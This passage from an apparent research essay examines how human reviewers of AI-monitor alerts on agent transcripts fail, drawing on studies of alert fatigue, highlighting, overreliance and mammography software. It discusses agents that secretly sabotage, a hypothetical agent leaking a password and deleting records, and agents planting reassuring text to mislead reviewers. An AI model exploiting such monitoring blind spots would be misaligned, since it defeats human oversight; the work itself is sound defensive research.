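An analyst who read only that top tenth would open about 920 alerts instead of 9,186 and would miss one real alert. About 95% of the alerts in the shorter list would still be false. Uetz and colleagues didn't test any analysts, so they leave to future studies whether people stay attentive through such a list. Only one of their eight collections contained ordinary activity from a real company, and the others came from test networks with simulated users.

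Analysts can also prevent false alerts by adding exceptions to the detection rules. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) examines nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules that many organisations use. Maintainers narrowed a rule by adding exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew exceptions 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of the exceptions were still in force after three years. Exceptions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection covering a particular method of attack.

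Dhananjeyan and U suggest a reason, though they didn't test it. People usually review a rule because it has raised an alert, and an exception prevents those alerts. Each exception may have been sensible when someone added it, but nothing prompts anyone to look at it again. Suppose the invented company grew tired of alerts about clean-up scripts and set its monitor to ignore those scripts. The monitor would then raise no alert when the agent used one to delete 12,000 customer records, and reviewers would not be pointed to any passage.

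Pointers could make exceptions safer before that stage by showing developers which harmless command causes the false alerts, so that they can exclude only that command and keep monitoring the other scripts. Developers could also give every exception an expiry date, so that it comes up for review even without an alert.

### Whether pointers would cure fatigue

Pointers shorten each review, but none of the studies above tested whether adding them to alerts keeps people attentive for longer. The studies' results do suggest which causes of alert fatigue pointers could affect.

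Pointers should help most when reviewers have good reason for saving effort. If 14% of alerts are real and a pointer cuts the extra time for a careful look from 20 minutes to 5, catching each additional problem takes about 2 hours instead of 8. More alerts are then worth a careful look. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one participant complained of needing six clicks to get a single answer. A pointer removes that kind of searching. Shorter reviews may also reduce the decline in reviewers' vigilance, unless the company fills the saved time with more alerts.

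Pointers wouldn't remove the other causes of alert fatigue. They don't change the share of alerts that are real, so reviewers would still rarely see a real problem and would still learn to distrust a monitor that is usually wrong.

Anthropic's experiment gives a stronger reason for doubt. The text of the prompt was the dangerous command itself, so the testers were, in effect, already looking at the passage a perfect pointer would have shown them. They still approved 86.4% of the commands. They might have approved fewer if the prompt had plainly stated what each command would destroy, but Anthropic didn't test this.

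### Reviewers who stop looking and reviewers who can't tell

A person can approve a harmful action without reading the request, or read the request and not understand what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in a study of 290 public reports about coding agents that misused files or could have done so. Human review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had chosen to let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information to make a real decision. These counts add up to more than 105 because at least six reports involved both problems.

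People post reports when something has gone wrong, so these counts don't show how often either problem occurs. But they suggest that, in reports where review failed, people more often weren't looking at all. Anthropic's usage figures suggest the same: 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

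A highlight can't help users who have turned off the screen where it would appear. They need an automatic check to handle routine requests, so that they see fewer requests and the rest seem worth reading. Highlights also can't help reviewers who work after the fact if they close alerts without opening the transcript, which the company can detect from its access logs.

Pointers are much better suited to the 31 uninformative requests. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, the agent asks to run setup.py, a file whose code the user can't see. Running such a file is a routine step when installing software. The clean-up script at step 305 of the invented run would look just as ordinary. A pointer to step 112, where the agent copied the production password into the script, would show the reviewer what the script was about to do.

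That works only if the transcript contains the explanation. If the agent downloaded setup.py without displaying its contents, the reviewer needs a record of what the file did. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that provides this record by holding an agent's changes in a temporary area and listing the files affected. The user can accept or discard the changes at the end. In tests on 112 routine tasks, it interrupted users less often than the usual prompts, and the agents completed 99% of the tasks either way. Fewer interruptions don't guarantee better decisions, but the user can at least judge a command by its effects and not just its name.

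Trained reviewers who examine an alert can also have trouble identifying its cause. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese gave 12 full-time analysts at a European security centre six cases built from the centre's own alarms, and asked them to decide whether each alarm was true or false and explain why. The analysts' decisions were right 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. More experienced or more confident analysts didn't give better explanations. Some analysts complained that information was missing, although they had all the tools they needed to find it.

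An analyst who correctly dismisses an alarm for the wrong reason may dismiss the next one when it is real, or write an exception that is too broad. The percentages are rough because they come from 12 people at one centre, but these analysts were still investigating alarms. The evidence was somewhere in more than 30,000 logged events, and they often couldn't pick out the part that explained the alarm. A pointer is meant to show them that part.

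## Whether marked evidence helps reviewers judge correctly or makes them defer

Marking the right log entries might have helped those analysts understand more of the alarms, or they might have taken the marks as proof of an attack and stopped investigating. Few experiments test this with agent transcripts. Most of the evidence comes from people who checked facts, sums, mazes or web searches with an AI's help.

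### Why pointers should make people check more

The hopeful argument has four premises:

1. Checking an AI's verdict takes effort, so people often accept it unchecked.
2. A pointer reduces that effort.
3. People check more when checking takes less effort.
4. People who check notice the AI's mistakes.

If all four are true, reviewers with pointers should defer less and judge more accurately.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people choose whether to defer by weighing the effort of checking against what they gain from being right. Many researchers had treated deference as a built-in bias. If an explanation takes as much effort to check as the task itself, people have no reason to use it, which could be why explanations had made so little difference in earlier experiments.

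The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people and a simulated AI that solved mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI named the correct one 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in a pilot. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. In the largest mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. As the researchers had predicted, the highlight made no difference in the smallest mazes, because people could easily solve those themselves. They expected a benefit in the medium mazes but didn't find one.

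The other studies varied the effort of checking the AI's answer and the reward for getting a maze right. When the AI described its route in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong answers than they did with the highlight. When the payment for each correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents, people accepted fewer wrong answers. In a small exploratory test, the highlight turned blue wherever the route had broken through a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer.

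These results support the premises about effort, but the design of the mazes guaranteed that anyone who followed the highlight would find any mistake, because every wrong route passed through a wall. Transcripts have no such clear sign of error, and a pointer to a harmless command can look just like a pointer to a harmful one.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that says so, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. But if an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, the reader can't tell from the highlight that the review ends by calling the film terrible.

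Fok and Weld list 29 experiments in which people made decisions with an AI's advice and explanations. In their judgement, the explanations allowed verification in only five, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The combination beat both in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well without the explanations. All five experiments with text highlights were among the 24. The pattern is striking, but they sorted the experiments after the results were known.

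A pointer to step 305 of the invented run shows that the agent deleted customer records, just as the sentence about Ulm shows where Einstein was born. It doesn't show whether the agent had permission, so a reviewer who sees only the deletion is in the same position as the reader who sees only the praise.

### Why a highlight may make people check less

The opposing argument is that a highlight shows the reviewer where to look but also signals confidence that something is there. A reviewer who takes that signal as evidence has less reason to check the passage, even if the highlight makes checking easier.

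Earlier research gives this argument some support. Fok and Weld cite experiments in which people trusted an AI more simply because it gave an explanation, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. They also cite evidence of anchoring, where people who see an explanation before forming their own view stay close to that explanation.

In the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people accepted wrong answers no more often with written directions than with no explanation. This is evidence against the strongest version of the argument, that any explanation increases trust. But a highlight takes less effort to absorb than a list of directions, so it could still be a stronger signal.

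Reviewers should catch more of the AI's mistakes if pointers mainly make checking easier, and fewer if pointers mainly signal confidence. Overall accuracy can't distinguish between these effects, because a gain where the AI is right can hide a loss where it is wrong.

### How researchers measure overreliance

Vasconcelos and colleagues define overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept. This is easy to calculate, but it includes mistakes that people would have made without the AI. In a maze with four exits, someone guessing at random would match the AI's wrong answer 25% of the time.

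The alternative is to compare people with and without assistance on the cases where the assistance is wrong. Suppose reviewers with pointers escalate 40 of 100 false alerts, and those without escalate 38. By the simple measure, overreliance is 40%, but the pointers account for only two of the mistakes. The comparison is the better test of a pointer because it counts only the harm the pointer adds.

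Fok and Weld argue that people's reliance on an AI shouldn't be judged by outcomes. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI is right 99.999% of the time, accepting the AI's advice is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. They call reliance appropriate when people follow either their own judgment or the AI's, whichever is more likely to be right given what they know at the time. By that standard, reviewers at the invented company shouldn't treat an alert as proof, because only 14% of its filtered alerts are real.

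That 14% also makes overall accuracy a poor measure of reviewers, since someone who dismissed every alert would be right 86% of the time. A company therefore needs separate results for real and false alerts, and for right and wrong pointers. It could give reviewers a set of alerts with known answers, include some misleading pointers, and compare their results with those of colleagues who see no pointers.

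### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in detail at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Raters recruited online judged whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. They could get help from an AI fact-checker, which split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. A program checked that each quotation appeared word for word in the search results.

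The researchers also ran the fact-checker many times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. On the full set of 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for unaided raters. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. A company would want to send those cases to a person, so the main analysis covers only them.

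The experiment had ten conditions, with about 72 different people in each. One group worked without the fact-checker, one saw only its search results, and one saw the search results and the selected quotations. Six groups saw different combinations of its evidence and reasoning, its verdicts and its confidence. The last group saw a debate, which gave evidence and reasoning both for and against the sentence being accurate.

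| What raters saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The paper also gives the unaided group's overall accuracy as 69.3% in one place, but its separate figures for right and wrong verdicts imply 67.3%. The 45% figure follows from the other numbers in its row.

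Search results with quotations were the only form of assistance that clearly improved overall accuracy, to 73.3% from 67.3% in the unaided group. They helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. If they had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But the researchers compared nine forms of assistance with the same unaided group, which raises the odds that at least one would show such a gap by chance.

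Adding reasoning and verdicts made people follow the AI more closely. They did about 15 percentage points better where it was right and about 16 worse where it was wrong, so most of the benefit disappeared. Showing the overall verdict with a confidence score also made people do worse on sentences the AI got wrong. The verdict alone had no statistically clear effect on those sentences.

Two other groups made few additional mistakes but gained little accuracy. People who saw only the search results were right 68.7% of the time, and those who read the debate, 64.9%. The debate contained twice as much text as the next longest form of assistance, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many raters ignored it.

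Unlike the pointers in the hopeful argument, the quotations didn't save time. Every form of assistance made raters slower, and the quotations added more time than most. The researchers suggest that raters were opening and reading the linked pages. Quotations may have improved accuracy by leading raters to check more, rather than do the same checking faster.

Paying raters for accuracy didn't solve the problem of deference. In an additional test, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. With the bonus, unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI had got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, so the money seems to have made them try harder. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same bonus. In the maze studies, a bonus had reduced deference, perhaps because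 anyone who makes an effort can see a line crossing a wall, whereas even a careful reader can miss bad reasoning about a fact.

Quotations also stopped making a significant difference after the raters had gained practice. In a later round with people from the same pool, unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences rose to 74.1%, slightly above the earlier accuracy with quotations. Showing raters the AI's full output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. The researchers didn't assign practice at random, so some of the improvement could have come from weaker raters leaving the pool.

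Between those two rounds, the researchers used the fact-checker's answers for the confident cases and the majority votes of raters who had quotations for the uncertain ones. This combination was right on 91.3% of all sentences, compared with 89.3% when the raters worked unaided and 87.7% for the AI alone. However, some of the raters with quotations had taken part before, so practice may account for some of the two-point gain.

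### Faster checking with opposite results

Two studies in which highlights did save time reached opposite results on the AI's mistakes.

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, tested Highlighted Chain of Thought, a method in which a language model marks the important facts in a question, then writes its solution with matching colours wherever it uses those facts. Sixty-three students had at most two minutes to decide whether each solution to an arithmetic or reading problem was correct. Half of the solutions were wrong. One group saw the highlights and the other saw the same solutions without them, so any difference between the groups should come from the highlights.

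*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) studied a task closer to transcript review. The HANSEL system takes the log of an agent that has searched the web for a user, picks out the pages behind its answer and highlights the relevant parts in red. The pages are live and keep the agent's search terms and filters, which the user can change. Fourteen participants each checked eight answers, four of which were wrong, and corrected any mistakes they found. They used HANSEL for half of the tasks. For the other half, they had the agent's answer and links to the pages it had visited. They could read the agent's step-by-step log in both conditions.

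| What people checked | Average time | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions with highlights | 47.3 seconds | 84.5% | 54.8% |
| The same solutions without highlights | 62.4 seconds | 78.8% | 72.2% |
| Agent answers with HANSEL's live pages | 130.4 seconds | 96.4% | 67.9% |
| Agent answers with links | 167.7 seconds | 89.3% | 60.7% |

The times for the agent answers cover only the tasks that participants got right, but the saving was almost the same across all tasks.

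Highlights made the students about a quarter faster but much worse at noticing wrong solutions. The share they noticed fell by 17 points to 54.8%, little better than guessing. Scores varied widely between students. If the two groups were about the same size, that drop is probably too large to be chance, but the 6-point gain on correct solutions could be.

Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would improve overall accuracy in ordinary use, because language models are right more often than not. By their figures, the gain on right answers outweighs the loss on wrong ones only if the AI is right more than about 75% of the time. A chatbot may be right that often on school problems, but most alerts are false. If reviewers behaved like these students and 14% of alerts were real, highlights would reduce their overall accuracy from about 73% to 59%. Reviewers may well behave differently,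 but the calculation shows why highlights that help a chatbot's users could be harmful in alerts.

HANSEL's users were faster too, and they showed no sign of deferring more. They were correct in 82.1% of tasks with it and 75.0% without it, and the difference was similar whether the agent's answer was right or wrong. The gain was only four more correct answers out of 56, which could easily be chance. The study was too small to rule out a modest harm.

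Participants' confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 on a seven-point scale, a clearer increase than in their accuracy. Some used the highlighted pages as a starting point for their own checks. Others confirmed that the agent had taken the expected actions and then accepted its answer without checking whether those actions were correct. Zhang, Hwang and Nam warn that this could lead to overtrust. Participants knew that a researcher was watching, which may have made them more careful than they would be at work.

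### Two suggested answers, or none

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) tested another way to avoid giving people a single verdict. GPT-5-mini suggested its two most likely answers to a question and briefly explained each, and the person chose an answer. The questions covered general knowledge, long texts and detecting deception, and the suggestions were tested on those where the model's confidence was lowest.

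The suggestions raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model's preferred answer was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance. Xu and colleagues describe this as overreliance, but people did no worse with the suggestions, even when the model was wrong. The results are stronger evidence that the suggestions rarely helped people catch the model's mistakes than that they caused new ones. People also tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was right.

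Some questions used agent transcripts from SHADE-Arena, in which some agents secretly carry out a harmful side task. Without help, the majority vote of ordinary online participants was right on only 42.2% of these questions, versus 57.8% for GPT-5-mini. People noticed signs that resembled everyday fraud, while the model was better at finding sabotage hidden in routine operations. Only about ten of these transcripts appeared in questions with suggestions, too few to show whether the suggestions helped.

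Assistance can also direct people to the wrong question. In another condition, the model divided each question into smaller ones and passed the hardest parts to people. For conversations that might contain deception, these smaller questions were about the topic, such as gardening, and never about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. People's accuracy on the deception questions didn't improve.

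*Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019) tested highlighting without a suggested answer. Online workers read research abstracts and product reviews and answered simple questions, such as whether a study involved older adults. The researchers graded the highlights by hand and varied the share of documents with useful ones from none to all. Highlighting reduced the effort of classifying the texts but didn't make workers more accurate, and poor highlights could make them less accurate. So badly chosen passages can lead to mistakes even when the AI's verdict is hidden.

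### What could explain the differences

An AI's verdict seems to mislead people most when something appears to justify it. In the DeepMind experiments, quotations helped when people had to draw their own conclusions, but the same kind of evidence shown alongside the AI's reasoning and verdicts led them to repeat its mistakes. The students in the highlighting study also saw a complete solution, and the colours made it look better supported.

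Reviewers of alerts know that the monitor flagged the transcript, so a company can't hide the monitor's verdict from them entirely. It could still withhold the score and reasoning until the reviewer has read the evidence. It could also mix in some transcripts that the monitor didn't flag, so that being assigned a transcript no longer implies that something is wrong.

Who wrote the marked text also matters. DeepMind's AI chose quotations that people had written, so a quotation could contradict the AI's conclusion. Jain and colleagues suggest that good evidence may have remained useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. In the highlighting study, the model marked facts from the question and its own statements about them. A solution could use every highlighted fact and still contain an error in the reasoning that connects them.

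Transcripts contain both kinds of text. A tool result listing 12,000 deleted rows is independent evidence, much like a quotation from a web page. An agent's statement that the database team approved the deletion is closer to the model's own reasoning.

Access to the source helps reviewers only if they also get some guidance. DeepMind's raters could open the web pages the quotations came from, and HANSEL's users could change the agent's search. In one example, the agent had looked for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit, and a user could correct the location on the page and see the right results. However, the DeepMind raters who had only search results could also open web pages, and they did no better than people without help. The workers in the study by Ramírez and colleagues had the full text, but poor highlights could still mislead them. The next section covers what they might overlook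 in the unmarked text.

How much reviewers gain from marked evidence depends partly on their own skill. Practised raters already found much of what the quotations would have shown them, but the AI's conclusions could still lead them away from correct answers. Experts sometimes need pointers too, as the security analysts' explanations showed. Practice probably makes pointers less useful only when it teaches people to find the evidence themselves, which is much harder in 30,000 log entries than in a web search about one sentence.

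### How far fact-checking resembles transcript review

Fact-checkers and alert reviewers both use passages selected by an AI to decide whether a claim is true. DeepMind's 280 uncertain sentences also resemble the alerts that a filter can't settle. The most useful lesson for transcript review is that evidence alone misled people less than evidence presented with an argument.

Pointers could help more with transcripts than they did with facts. The maze studies found a benefit only where the task was hard without help, and transcripts are much harder to search than any of the texts in these experiments. The agent runs in the HANSEL study averaged only about 12 steps.

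However, a quotation from a transcript is less likely to be enough to check a claim. A marked command can't confirm that an agent lacked permission to run it in the way that a web page can confirm that strawberries contain vitamin C. Sometimes the reviewer has to establish that no approval exists anywhere. If Fok and Weld's argument is right, a pointer that shows only the suspicious action should do little to help people reject a false alert.

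The agent under review may also have written some of the evidence. People who write web pages seldom know that a fact-checker will read their work, but an agent that is hiding something has a reason to leave reassuring statements in its transcript. None of these experiments tested people against an agent that was trying to mislead them.

The harm from deferring also depends on the alert. A reviewer who agrees with a false alert sends the company to investigate a harmless run, but if the reviewer trusts a pointer to the wrong passage, the company may miss a real problem. Most of the text experiments measured something close to the first mistake, because people were judging an answer the AI had given. They provide less evidence about the second, which is usually more serious for a company trying to catch sabotage.

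Professional alert reviewers are more like DeepMind's practised raters than its new ones. A company that finds a benefit in its reviewers' first week should repeat the comparison after a few months, because by then the quotations may no longer help and the monitor's verdicts may be doing harm.

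## What reviewers miss outside the marked passage

Reviewers can judge a marked passage correctly and still miss a problem because they assume the unmarked text is fine. Suppose the monitor marks only the approved deletion in the invented run. The reviewer rightly clears it and closes the alert without seeing the production password on the public forum.

Psychologists call it an error of omission when a person fails to act because an automated aid gave no sign of a problem. This differs from accepting the aid's wrong verdict, and from ending a search after finding one problem, which radiologists call satisfaction of search.

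| Mistake | In the invented run | What would make it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a wrong verdict | The monitor marks the forum post but calls the password a dummy, and the reviewer agrees | Leaving the verdict out of the alert |
| Error of omission | The monitor marks only the approved deletion, and the reviewer clears it and closes the alert | Showing the transcript without marks |
| Stopping after the first find | Nobody approved the deletion, and the reviewer escalates it and reads no further | Having no other problem in the transcript |

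Stopping after the first find often does less damage than an error of omission, because the company investigates an escalated alert and may come across the forum post, while nobody looks again at a closed alert.

### Marks on mammograms

In 1998, American regulators approved computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on screening mammograms. These are X-ray images that doctors use to look for breast cancer in women without symptoms. The radiologist decides whether each mark means anything, and usually it doesn't. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology, cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks. It also describes two American rules that seem designed to prevent errors of omission. Radiologists must read the image before they see the marks, and they must not disregard a finding because the software left it unmarked.

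Computer-aided detection software spread quickly, at a cost of over $400 million a year. But Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, concludes from the clinical research that it did little to help radiologists find cancer. After seven American facilities adopted it between 1998 and 2002, the share of cancer-free mammograms they correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%. They found 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, up from 4.15, a difference that could easily be chance.

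Radiologists did not catch more cancers with the software when they read digital mammograms. Between 2003 and 2009, 271 American radiologists read about 496,000 digital mammograms with the software and 130,000 without it. They caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, a difference that again could be chance. The 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software caught 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. That gap is probably too large to be chance, but radiologists may have used the software more often for difficult cases.

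These totals combine cancers that the software marked with cancers that it missed. If the marks helped radiologists find the first group but made them more likely to miss the second, the totals could show no effect.

### Cancers the software failed to mark

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, looked at the two groups separately. An earlier British trial with 50 readers had found that the marks made no significant difference to average performance, but it included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed. Alberdi and colleagues therefore chose 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed. It had put no marks on nine of the 20 and had marked only the wrong places on the other 11.

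Twenty professional readers judged the cases with the marks. They caught so few cancers that the researchers recruited another 19 readers to judge the same cases without marks. Experienced readers then helped identify six cancers that were probably invisible on the images. The table leaves out these six and shows how often readers correctly called the woman back for further tests.

| What the software had done | Readers who saw the marks | Readers who didn't |
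|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places | 55% | 67% |
| Marked nothing | 33% | 54% |

The readers with marks fell furthest behind the readers without marks when the software had marked nothing. Some of that gap may have arisen because the readers without marks were readier to call anyone back. They called back slightly more healthy women, and they also did better on cancers that the software had marked correctly, though that last difference could be due to chance. The researchers couldn't assign readers to the groups at random because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. But the group without marks had six radiologists and the other group had 12, so better qualifications don't explain why the group without marks did better.

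A general readiness to call women back could explain much of the 12-point gap in the middle row, since the gap for correctly marked cancers was already 9 points. It explains the 21-point gap in the bottom row less convincingly. This difference matters for transcripts because an alert with pointers is most like the middle row, where something is marked but the real problem is elsewhere. The bottom row is more like a transcript that raised no alert, which a reviewer would rarely open.

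The readers had some reason to trust an unmarked image. All those who saw the marks had taken part in the earlier trial, where the software missed about a third of the cancers. In the new set it missed two-thirds, and nobody told them this. Only ten of the 20 filled in a questionnaire afterwards, and four of those ten thought the software had missed the same share as before. Alberdi and colleagues point out that when software puts false marks on most images, an image without marks may be more informative than one with them. In the earlier trial, readers who were unsure about a healthy woman's case tended to move towards the correct decision when they saw it with the software. Relying on the software in the same way would lead them to miss a cancer it failed to mark.

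Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. A reader might search an unmarked image less thoroughly and miss the cancer. Or the reader might notice something odd but decide it is harmless because the software didn't mark it. A transcript reviewer could make the second mistake by seeing the forum post, wondering about it, and concluding that the monitor would have marked a real leak. Telling that reviewer to read more of the transcript wouldn't help, because they had already seen the post.

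Marks can increase the number of cancers found even when the software misses many of them. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists reread mammograms that earlier readers had passed as normal, including those of 31 women who later turned out to have cancer. The software marked the right place in only 16 of the 31. The radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings with the marks and 32.2% without them. With the marks, they also wrongly called back more of the other women, 23.9% instead of 16.9%.

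### Looking before seeing the marks

Fewer than 1% of screening mammograms show a cancer, so an experiment with realistic rates takes more readings than most radiologists have time for. Psychologists have used untrained volunteers instead. Rarity itself makes people miss a larger share of targets. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that Kunar describes, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

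In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) had people search for cancers in mammograms with marks added. Correct marks helped people find cancers, but people missed many more when the mark was in the wrong place or absent. The paper also describes work by Drew and colleagues, who had people search for a letter T among Ls and found that wrong marks did more harm when Ts were rare. A second, unmarked problem in a transcript is probably rare too.

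Kunar's 2022 study tested whether the American rule about reading the image first reduces the harm. Twenty volunteers each judged 1,000 mammograms with the marks visible from the start, and 1,000 where the marks appeared only after they had given a first answer, which they could then change. One image in ten contained a cancer. The software marked 60% of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place for 20%, and left 20% unmarked.

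Overall, volunteers missed 29% of cancers when they saw the marks immediately and 21% when they looked at the images first. The improvement came from images with a mark in the wrong place. Looking first made no clear difference when a cancer had no mark, and it made people slightly worse when the mark was correct, raising the share of those cancers they missed from 6% to 11%.

Even the improvement may not mean that the volunteers found the cancer. They answered only "present" or "absent" and never showed where they thought it was. Their second look took about half a second, compared with 1.25 seconds for the first, so they probably didn't search the image again. Kunar thinks they more likely trusted that the software had found something they had missed. If so, some of them gave the right answer because of a mark in the wrong place. A transcript reviewer who did the same would escalate the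 right run but send investigators to a harmless passage.

Eye-tracking gives another reason to doubt the rule. Kunar describes a study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people who expected marks to appear after their first pass looked at less of the image during it than people who had no software. They may have relied on the marks to catch what they missed.

Kunar also let people choose whether to see the marks, and they asked to see them on only 34% of images. When the marks were optional, people missed more cancers than when the marks appeared automatically (32% versus 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% versus 30%). Reviewers could therefore seldom use an interface's pointers if they have to click a button to see them.

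Other studies changed how the software presents its results. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) tested a written message beside the image, partly because marks on the image grab attention and cover some of the tissue. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023) reports that people find more cancers when they know the software can be wrong.

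### How newer software changed the results

Results have improved with newer software, which can give each mammogram a risk score as well as marking it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of Sweden's MASAI, the first randomised trial of such software in a screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

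In the AI-supported group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

| Result | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
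| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The figures for cancers found at screening come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, which also reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. The gain was less certain early in the trial. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, cited in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), found 6.1 and 5.1 cancers per 1,000, a difference just short of statistical significance.

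The result most relevant to errors of omission is the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. If AI support had made radiologists overlook many unmarked cancers, this number should have risen. It was 12% lower, though the true effect could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to test whether AI support was no more than 20% worse, and the result met that standard, but it didn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

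The older software only marked suspicious areas and left the radiologist to judge each mark. MASAI also used the score to decide which women's images needed a second reader. Better software and better use of radiologists' time could each explain the improvement. The trial compared two complete ways of working, so it can't separate these explanations or show how marks affected any one radiologist. Marks might still have made radiologists overlook some unmarked cancers while the rest of the system found enough others to make up for those missed.

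A low score can also be wrong. In Norwegian screening data, the software version used in MASAI gave its top score to 45.0% of interval cancers, and a newer version gave it to 44.5%. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the mammograms from women with these cancers would have gone to one radiologist instead of two, though some of the cancers may not have been visible at the time.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results, so they couldn't take a missing mark as reassurance while they read. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had picked it out. This arrangement did better than the usual one.

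### From images to transcripts

A radiologist can take in a whole mammogram within seconds, so they will usually at least glance at an unmarked cancer. A reviewer can't do this with a 400-step transcript, and an unmarked passage may never appear on the screen. Errors of omission could therefore be much more common in transcript review.

But reviewers without pointers wouldn't read most of the transcript either. In the earlier workload example, a reviewer spent 25 minutes looking for the relevant passage without a pointer and 2 minutes with a correct one. At 250 words a minute, the reviewer could read about 6,250 words of a 150,000-word transcript in 25 minutes and 500 words in 2 minutes. A reviewer reading at random would almost certainly miss a particular short passage in both cases, with about a 4% chance of finding it without the pointer and 0.3% with it.

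Without a pointer, a reviewer looking for the cause of an alert might search for "password" and come across the forum post by accident. A pointer straight to the deletion removes the reason for that search. Reviewers given pointers therefore mostly lose accidental discoveries, and how many they lose depends on how well they would otherwise search and how often there is something else to find. Wang and colleagues found a second, independent fault in some failed runs, but those were mistakes in ordinary tasks, and transcripts with two separate cases of misconduct may be much rarer.

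The harm also depends on how many problems the pointers leave unmarked, since those are the ones a reviewer may overlook. Text written by the monitored agent may influence where a monitor points, so an unmarked passage in a transcript is weaker reassurance than an unmarked area on an X-ray.

Two of the text experiments described earlier are consistent with errors of omission. The students who checked highlighted solutions may have skipped the unmarked reasoning, even though each solution was short enough to read in full, or the colours may have made the solutions more convincing. The online workers in the study by Ramírez and colleagues saw no verdict, so they could not have erred by accepting a wrong one. Poor highlights may have led them to ignore the unmarked text, or the marked text may have misled them.

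A company could find out which mistake its own reviewers make by planting the same leaked password in three versions of a transcript. The monitor marks a different, harmless passage in the first version and nothing in the second. If reviewers find the password less often in the first version than in the second, the mark is causing errors of omission. The third version also has no marks, but a second real problem replaces the harmless passage. If reviewers find the password less often in the third version than in the second, they are stopping after the first problem they find.

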